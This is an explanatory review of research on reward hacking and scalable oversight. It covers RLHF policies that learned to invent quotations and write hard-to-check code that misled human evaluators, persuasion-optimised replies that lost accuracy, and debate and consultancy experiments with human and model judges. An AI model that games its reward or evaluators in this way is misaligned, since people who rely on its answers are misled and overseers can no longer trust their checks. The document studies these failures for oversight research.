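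Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one copy against a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments. They trained another against a general reward model, which had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. The correlation between true correctness and people's verdicts was only 0.49.

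Thirty-five readers and ten student programmers then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes and could refer to the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
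| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance at judging whether answers were correct.

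The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes when judging the policy's outputs from after training than those from before.

The scoring makes the change look somewhat sharper than it was. Evaluators rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer, so some of the newly approved errors may come from people who moved only from unsure to 75% confident. On the reading task, though, more evaluators also became 100% confident in wrong answers.

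Before training, the policy already invented evidence for its answers to reading questions, but evaluators often found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy added quotations with precise figures for economic benefits, and one evaluator accepted the wrong answer because of the statistics. The trained policy also argued more consistently, whereas the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

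In the programming task, the trained policy wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. One of its wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the answer key. Correctness rose, and people approved far fewer additional errors. In the reading task, the arguments stayed unconvincing because training did not reward them, and evaluators often chose "not sure". This suggests that the errors' persuasiveness came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

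"Mislead" here describes the effect on people and needn't imply intent. Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, could detect wrong programs written by the policy in this study. It did little better than chance, although an earlier probe of this kind had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it after a trigger phrase. The probe may have done poorly because the policy had no internal record that its programs were wrong.

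### What the policy and the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward model. Reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even before reinforcement learning, the policy from the original code chose B 88.5% of the time.

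The code turned out to cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that in about 86 to 88% of cases the shortened one no longer contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full text, so the estimate is probably close.

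A policy that answered the other 12% perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right in

$$0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

or 56% of cases, and the original policy started at about 52%. The reading experiment therefore gave accuracy almost no room to rise, and its failure to rise says little about the reward. The policy trained on the answer key did improve, perhaps by learning which kinds of option tend to be right, so the ceiling may have been somewhat higher than this estimate if that run used the same shortened passages.

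The reward models had even less information, since they saw the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. They could judge whether an argument sounded right, but not whether the passage supported it. An appendix to the original paper lists the inputs at each stage of training and doesn't mention the passage for either the reward models or the policy. Because the policy did receive the passage's opening, readers could hardly have known from the list that withholding the passage from the reward models was a design choice.

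Wen's team replied that they wanted the reward models to have the weaknesses of real evaluators, who don't have time to check every argument against a long article. They added that human judges in earlier debate experiments on the same reading task hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Wen's team also said that shortening passages is common in popular training software, but accepted that the leading laboratories can probably afford longer inputs.

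The reply is a better defense of the reward models than of the policy. Hurried evaluators are a realistic source of flawed rewards, and the study's readers had three minutes, enough to read about 720 words at 240 words a minute, or roughly a fifth of an average passage. But a developer who wants a policy to answer questions about a document will normally let it read the document. Without the document, the policy can't look up the answer, so training can improve only its argument.

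### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can't take inputs that long, with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer, and their prompts describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. With these changes, accuracy rose along with reward. They report an increase from 49% to 72% in one place and from 36% to 70% on the training curve, which includes early replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

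To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the newer model and prompts, shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance instead of reaching about 70%, which is strong evidence that access to the passage matters a great deal.

The same run doesn't support another of their claims, that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking. They report that the hacking had already disappeared in this run, while the text was still missing. The newer model or the new prompts must have removed it, but they didn't test those changes separately.

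They also define reward hacking too narrowly for this dispute, counting it only when reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues claimed that a policy can become more convincing without becoming more correct, which can happen while accuracy stays flat. If reward rose in the run with near-chance accuracy, the policy might still have become better at persuading people.

Nobody asked people to judge the repaired policies, so it isn't known whether their remaining errors became more persuasive. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72% but people's approval of wrong answers also rose, from 47% to 70%, as in the original study. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would go from

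$$0.51 \times 0.47 \approx 0.24 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.28 \times 0.70 \approx 0.20$$

People would believe fewer errors overall, but each error would be harder to spot. The repair's training curves don't show whether this happened or whether errors became no more convincing.

The repair covers only one of the three experiments. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and Chandna and colleagues had an academic budget. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, though it lacked the passage too, or the programming task, where the code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most of the programming problems were complete and the evaluators could run tests, so the criticism weakens this result less than it weakens the reading results.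 The programming result shows what can happen when a reward is based only on what busy people check, but it isn't evidence about what a learned reward model prefers.

### Scorers that can't check the evidence

The two teams disagree about what counts as a realistic experiment, but one explanation fits both sets of results. A scorer that can't see the evidence has to judge an argument by features that usually accompany correct answers. Once a policy learns to produce those features for every answer, they no longer help the scorer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

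Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and 80% of the arguments for right answers contain a fitting quotation, compared with 40% of the arguments for wrong ones. A scorer that can't open the passage can still use Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{quotation})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{quotation})} = \frac{0.8}{0.4} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 2$$

Arguments with a quotation are right 67% of the time, compared with 25% for arguments without one. Across all the answers, the scorer's estimates average 50%, which matches the true accuracy.

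Suppose training then teaches the policy to put a quotation in every argument, inventing one where necessary. Its answers are still right half the time, but the scorer now gives each a 67% chance of being right. Reward has risen by a third with no change in accuracy, even though the scorer's original preference for quotations was sensible. If the scorer can check each quotation against the passage, invented ones no longer raise the reward, and the policy has a stronger incentive to find the right answer.

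Like the penalty on hedges, this problem appears only once training changes what the policy writes, so a benchmark of fixed answers can miss it.

It is easy to give a reward model the evidence when the question comes with a story, but many prompts have no source text. When a patient asks a GP persona about a rare drug interaction, the reward model sees only the question and the reply, so it has to rely on what it learned about medicine in training. That is probably enough for a question about antibiotics and colds, but it may not be for an obscure interaction. A precise invented dose could then earn the same reward as the invented quotation, as invented details about made-up events did in the counterfactual tests. The repaired experiment is therefore more reassuring about questions on supplied documents than about open questions.

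Neither team tested the effect of an assigned role. The prompt in the repaired experiment told the policy to act as an "expert text analysis agent" with a scholarly, assertive tone, but Chandna and colleagues didn't compare it with a prompt that left out the role. In both teams' reading experiments, the policy argued for an answer it had chosen itself, so the dispute is about persuasive argument in general rather than role performance.

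### A reward model trained to pick persuasive replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that did assign the models a side. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes on average with a model prompted to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

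The task resembles the student debater's, with a fixed conclusion but checkable claims. The topics covered 707 political issues.

To build a reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change, given the conversation so far. In later conversations, the policy generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect, whether or not it was true. This is best-of-n selection, so the policy itself didn't change.

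Because this reward model was built to favor persuasion, it shows how much accuracy falls when the score measures persuasion alone, but not whether ordinary reward models favor persuasion.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automatic ones. All of those messages came from an older version of GPT-4o in the first experiment, before any selection for persuasiveness. If persuasive replies contain errors that are harder for a language model to catch, the automatic ratings will understate the loss of accuracy.

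Overall, the automatic checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Models instructed to be persuasive still mostly made true claims.

The next table compares several changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Both columns are in percentage points. The baselines for the two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, are the same models after ordinary chat training.

| Change | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
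|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies, Llama-3.1 | +2.32 | -2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on highly persuasive conversations, Llama-3.1 | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | -12.53 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information instead of a request for facts, Llama-3.1 405B | -0.73 (not significant) | -2.51 |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, enough to match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This large gain came with a loss of about two points in accuracy. The same method added only 0.63 points on average to models that their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

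Fine-tuning on conversations selected for persuasiveness, by contrast, made the Llama models more accurate but no more persuasive, perhaps because many of the conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

The newer GPT-4o version had the largest gain in persuasiveness and the largest loss in accuracy. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed between the versions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a reward model was responsible.

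### Why accuracy fell

The reward model also increased the number of checkable claims in the Llama models' conversations, by 1.15 on average. If an ordinary conversation had six claims and 80% were accurate, these changes would produce the following:

| | Claims | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reward model | 6.00 | 4.80 | 1.20 |
| With the reward model | 7.15 | 5.56 | 1.59 |

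The participant would hear more true claims and more false ones. About 66% of the added claims would be accurate, as one would expect if the policy made its best-supported points anyway and then added weaker ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues found more evidence that people merely received the false claims along with everything else than that the false claims persuaded them. Telling the larger Llama model to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Overall, experimental conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the total number of claims was held constant.

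However, the number of claims alone can't explain the reward model's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, across prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the reward model's 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. Unless those claims were unusually effective, the reward model must also have been choosing replies for other qualities, which nobody has identified.

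The loss of accuracy might also be larger in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection can choose only from replies that the policy would sometimes write. If 1% of a policy's replies contain a persuasive falsehood, at least one of 12 samples will contain it about 11% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such a reply common. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, so their 2.22 points may not be an upper limit.

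### The effect of asking for more facts

Prompts telling the model to give information reduced accuracy far more than the reward model did. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The prompt to focus on presenting many high-quality facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to use storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and other techniques from persuasion research were less persuasive, and some did worse than the basic instruction.

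The information prompt, which asked for high-quality facts, lowered the share of claims that were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The GPT-4o version also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

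These losses are separate from the reward model's 2.22 points. The reward model always compared replies to the same prompt, so it couldn't select the information prompt over others, and random assignment gave conversations with and without the reward model a similar mix of prompts. The two effects can therefore add up. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

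A role prompt such as "You are a leading expert; support your case with evidence" may make a policy's answers less accurate before a reward model scores them. Suppose an experiment compares a role prompt with a plain one and finds more errors in the highest-scoring answers to the role prompt. Researchers can't attribute the extra errors to the reward model without checking how many errors there were in all the answers the policy produced for each prompt.

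### A reward for agreement and certainty words

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, replaced the learned reward model with a hand-written reward that directly favored the suspected faults. Each training prompt contained a trivia question and a wrong answer from the user. In one, the user suggested that Keanu Reeves painted *The Dance Class* (it was Edgar Degas) and asked whether the model agreed.

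The reward used a list of words to judge whether a reply agreed with the user, which scored 1, or contradicted the user, which scored -1. Any other reply scored 0.2. Words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" could add at most 0.5. An honest correction containing the word "actually" scored -1, while "Absolutely, yes" scored about 1.18. No developer would use such a reward, but it provides a simple test of whether rewarding confident agreement damages calibration.

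After 750 training steps, Qwen3-8B's calibration was slightly worse, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, Sahoo measured an expected calibration error of 0.097 before training and 0.103 after. A difference at least that large would appear about 38% of the time if training had no effect. Accuracy also hardly changed, going from 55.6% to 54.9%. The "collapse" in the paper's title therefore describes where the trend might lead rather than a measured result. Sahoo acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant and estimates that detecting so small a change reliably would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions or a stronger training signal.

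The training method may explain part of the weak effect. For each prompt, the model generated four replies, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of the three prompts that Sahoo inspected. If all four replies correct the user and score -1, none is above average, so training does not push the model toward agreement. This fits what Shapira and colleagues found, that rare agreement stays rare under a modest reward.

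The measurement also missed the behavior that the reward targeted. Sahoo rewarded what the model wrote but measured the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, with no user suggesting an answer. A policy could learn to write "absolutely" in every reply without changing those probabilities, much like the model in DeVilling's trivia example. A closer test would count how often the trained policy endorses planted errors in its written replies and compare how certain its wording is with how often it is right.

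## Judges who hear arguments for right and wrong answers

The readers in Wen and colleagues' study saw one argument for each answer, and no opponent pointed out the invented quotations. In other experiments, researchers who know the correct answer assign language models to argue for right and wrong answers, then ask a judge to pick the correct one. They can therefore count how often a good argument leads the judge to pick a wrong answer. The arguing models have an assigned side but no persona, and the judges are people or prompted language models, not trained reward models.

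### One advocate or two

In consultancy, one model argues for one of two answers while the judge asks it questions. Researchers usually run each question twice, once with the consultant assigned the correct answer and once with the wrong one. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and the judge reads the exchange before choosing. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, reasoning that a lie should be harder to defend than to expose.

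*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from QuALITY, the dataset behind Wen and colleagues' reading task. The advocates could read the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. A tool checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. Each of the two debaters could write 150 words per turn and a consultant 300, so three rounds of either format came to at most 900 words.

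The advocates in the main test were copies of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, in which a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive argument. These are the percentages of questions that judges answered correctly:

| | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A language model that could read the story itself scored 92.5%.

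Consultancy helped people even though half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, presumably because verified quotations are real evidence no matter who supplies them. Debate added another 10 points for people and 22 for the language models. When human judges made mistakes in consultancy, it was most often because they failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debate, it was usually because the debater for the correct answer made a weak case with poorly chosen quotations.

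### Why more persuasive advocates can help or harm

Khan and colleagues then compared advocates of different strengths. Language-model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

For consultancy, let $w_R$ be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and $w_W$ how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. With equal numbers of each,

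$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w_R + (1 - w_W)\big]$$

If the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, accuracy is 65%. Suppose selection for persuasiveness raises these rates to 90% and 76%. The consultant now wins more often whichever answer it defends, but the judge's accuracy falls to 57%. If the consultant always won, the judge's accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

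In the experiment, consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from selection than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so they had more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers.

In a debate, one side can win only if the other loses. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength from chess. With $E_R$ for a debater's rating when it argues for the right answer and $E_W$ for its rating when it argues for the wrong one, a judge watching two copies of that debater should be right with probability

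$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_W - E_R)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where about 174 Elo points equal one point of reward. If the debater arguing for the right answer leads by 100 points, the judge is accurate 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead raises that to 76%. If selection adds 150 points to that debater and 50 to the opponent, both become more persuasive and the judge becomes more accurate. If it adds 100 to each, the judge's accuracy doesn't change.

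With two advocates, persuasion favors the truth only if greater persuasiveness helps the right side more than the wrong one, and verified quotations probably explain much of why it did. The debater defending the right answer can quote the sentence that settles the question, while the opponent has only passages that look helpful out of context. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without a way to verify evidence, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

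The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The underlying language model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness, so the more persuasive debaters may have raised accuracy partly because they were more capable and found better evidence.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared ordinary sampling from Gemini Pro 1.5 with choosing the most persuasive of four arguments from the same model. Selection seems to have raised the debaters' Elo rating but didn't noticeably change the judges' accuracy. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because their method used fewer samples and a different selector, but it makes the benefit of selecting persuasive debaters less certain.

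### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues also asked whether debate still helps when the judge has all the information. They used nine sets of questions, and the judges were four language models, with no people. In three sets, only the advocates could read an article containing the answer. In five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. The ninth set included images, which the judge could also see.

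Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy across the tasks. But consultancy is a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with no arguments at all was much less favorable to debate. For the text-only questions, it came out as follows:

| Judge | Debate against no arguments, article hidden | Debate against no arguments, nothing hidden |
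|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Every judge did better when given the article than with debate. Much of debate's benefit on the hidden-article questions may therefore have come from supplying information the judges lacked.

Assigning half the consultants a wrong answer is also unlike ordinary training, in which a policy usually argues for the answer it considers right. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. Its choice was correct for 88% of the hidden-article questions and 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden. The consultant convinced the judge about as easily when its choice was wrong as when it was right.

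Suppose the consultant is right 84% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers regardless. The judge is then right in

$$0.84 \times 0.9 + 0.16 \times 0.1 \approx 0.77$$

or 77% of cases, which is worse than accepting everything. If the judge's verdict served as a reward, training would reinforce the consultant's existing mistakes. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices, at the cost of rejecting some right ones.

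Debaters arguing for the correct answer may be more persuasive partly because they believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an effect of belief on questions for which even the debaters have no established answer. On benchmark questions, a capable model's beliefs are mostly true, so the effects of belief and truth are hard to separate. But when a model is mistaken, its belief could make the case for the wrong answer more persuasive.

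Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when an opponent helps a fully informed judge. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a critic chose whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

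In three of five pairings of models, letting the judge hear a critic as well as the solver's defense raised that score by 7 to 16 points and cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. For one of these two pairings, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that judges had done their own checking in 67 to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one.

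Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that an opponent needs to be good at finding errors and that the judge needs to test the opponent's claims. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

Judges have few prior opinions about a story they have not read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead chose ten scientific and technological topics and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates, and the judges had no source text or verified quotations.

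People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only confused people into guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the 57.6% result a margin of error of about 10 points. Two more groups read debates before discussing them with other judges. The three groups together seem to have contained 324 people. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after reading, with a margin of error of about 5 points if their verdicts were independent. This is better evidence that the debates moved people toward the truth, though the gain is much smaller than the one Khan and colleagues found with verified quotations.

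*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Arguments had mixed effects on the accuracy of the language models that Carro and colleagues used as judges. When not told to hold a particular belief, the models usually answered correctly without an argument, so an argument could mislead them more often than it could inform them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, although chance could explain the second drop. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate.

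Presentation can affect people's verdicts even when an opponent gets to reply. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches were styled to exploit biases in human judgment. This styling moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

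The researchers kept only style changes that had already swayed at least one language-model judge, so a typical change probably has a smaller effect. If both sides learned to write this way, the effects might roughly cancel. But the side with weaker evidence has more reason to rely on presentation, which could make judgments less accurate. The study didn't test an advocate without an opponent, so it can't show whether the opponent reduced the effect.

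Checking the facts independently doesn't always protect people either. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people evaluated an AI system's answers and became more confident in them after researching the questions online, even when the answers were wrong. If annotators in RLHF behave the same way, giving them time to look things up could make them more confident in their mistaken choices without making the training labels more accurate.

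Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple method of supervising AI systems. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and the model is right about 80% of the others. Together they score

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88$$

or 88%, which beats a model that is right 80% of the time on its own. But the person has caught no errors on the questions they couldn't answer. If the questions become so hard that the person knows only 5%, and the model is still right about 80% of the rest, the joint score falls to 81%. These results come from simple methods of supervision and not from debate, and Recchia and colleagues caution against applying them to supervision methods in general.

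### Verdicts as rewards

Model judges can also be misled when they grade a single answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive language raised the scores that language models gave to incorrect mathematics solutions by up to 8% on average. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of rhetoric in an explanation didn't predict how much it misled models judging answers about images. Penalizing obviously rhetorical answers may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

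In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favorable votes. When the judge saw only the solution, reward kept rising during training, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

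In another version, the policy also learned to play a critic, whose reward was the share of votes the solver lost. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key. But the critic needed a strict word limit because the judge favored length. In early runs without one, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. An opponent trained on the judge's verdicts has the same incentive to exploit the judge as the solver.

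This is direct evidence about an LLM judge as a source of reward, at least in mathematics. A trained reward model usually scores each answer separately, can't ask questions and receives no opposing argument, so it most resembles the judge in consultancy. The consultancy results therefore make it plausible that selecting answers for high reward-model scores could help wrong answers more than right ones when the model can't check the claims.

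The size of that risk is unknown. The judges were told to find the correct answer, whereas a reward model learns to predict which answer annotators prefer. It may have learned to give truth less weight than the judges did, or to detect errors that they missed. A debate judge also knows that the two sides contradict each other, while a reward model scoring a GP persona's advice has no such signal that the advice may be wrong. A judge's verdict also doesn't show how far apart a reward model's scores would be.

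Prompted judges and trained reward models can also disagree about the same pair of answers, as they did in Ghate and colleagues' tests with simulated users. To find out whether a reward model shares the judges' weaknesses, researchers would have to use it to score the debaters' arguments.

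## What research on human assessment found about rubrics and performance

Decades before anyone trained a reward model, education researchers began asking whether a polished performance can earn a high score without much substance. They studied lecturers, school students and trainee doctors, so their results are not direct evidence about reward models. But reward models learn from people's choices, and rubric rewards use a format that examiners have long used, so both could inherit faults already found in human grading.

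### The Doctor Fox lecture

In 1970, the American researchers Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had a professional actor lecture a small group of university teachers on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of research on lecturing, recounts that they filled a popular science article on game theory with ambiguities, made-up terms, fallacies and contradictions. The actor spoke for an hour, with lively gestures and irrelevant jokes, then took questions for half an hour.

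The teachers rated the lecture highly, and so did two more groups who watched it on film. Armstrong (1980) reports that none of the 55 people in the three groups, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, realized the lecture was nonsense. In 1973 the researchers concluded that Dr. Fox had seduced his listeners into an illusion of having learned something.

An actor playing an expert is about as close as a human study can come to a prompt that begins "You are a leading authority", but the evidence for an illusion of learning was weak. Nobody saw the same actor give a sound lecture, or give the nonsense in a dull voice, so the ratings can't show how much his delivery contributed. The researchers also didn't test what anyone had learned. Over 90% of respondents said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, which a baffling talk can also do. Walker points out that the researchers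 didn't ask whether people had understood it.

### Varying the content and the delivery

Ware and a new colleague, Williams, fixed several of these problems in 1975. The same actor recorded lectures of about 20 minutes on one medical topic, with high, medium or low coverage of the relevant points. He delivered each version once expressively and once flatly. Anecdotes and irrelevant details filled the remaining time in the lectures with less coverage. According to the abstract in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students each rated a lecture and took a 26-item test. The test covered every point in the high-coverage version.

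| | Effect of more content | Effect of more expressive delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Higher | Higher |
| Ratings | Higher if the delivery was flat, no difference if it was expressive | Higher |

Students gave fuller lectures higher ratings when the lecturer was dull. When he was lively, they rated thin and full lectures about the same, even though they learned less from the thin ones. Good delivery therefore raised ratings and also made them less sensitive to content. If annotators react to persuasive prose in the same way, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to give less credit for substance as the prose becomes more persuasive.

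The thin lectures left points out but weren't necessarily false, so the experiment is evidence about completeness and not about accuracy.

In 1976 Williams and Ware paid students for correct test answers, telling half of them about the money before the lecture and half only after they had rated it. Expressive delivery was no longer associated with higher test scores, but the expressive lecturer still received good ratings whatever he covered. In 1979 Perry, Abrami and Leventhal replaced the actor with a real professor who taught the students' own subject, then gave the students reading material for a week before a second test and rating. They found the Doctor Fox effect in only one of four groups, the students who had been promised extra credit but hadn't studied the material. Strømsø considers these results hard to interpret, but they suggest that raters who know more about a subject may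 be less swayed by delivery.

Researchers also disagreed about whether asking for several ratings, instead of one total, would keep delivery from affecting judgments of content. Meier and Feldhusen (1979) found that expressive delivery raised every rating on their form, even those unrelated to enthusiasm, while content affected only the rating of how well the lecturer explained things. When Marsh and Ware (1982) reanalyzed the earlier data, they found that delivery affected only the rating of the lecturer's enthusiasm and that content affected the rating of his knowledge. But this pattern depended on whether students had been promised payment. Delivery affected both ratings and test scores among students who hadn't, whereas only content mattered among those who had. Separate scores may therefore help, but a lively performance may still affect the score for knowledge.

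### Ratings and learning

In a 1982 meta-analysis of 12 versions of the experiment, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry concluded that expressive delivery had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while the reverse was true of content.

Suppose that expressive delivery adds 2 points to a lecturer's rating and 0.5 to students' test scores, while covering the full content adds 0.5 to the rating and 2 to the test scores. A university that promotes the lecturer with the higher rating would then choose a lively lecturer who covers little over a dull one who covers everything, even though the dull lecturer's students would score 1.5 points higher on the test.

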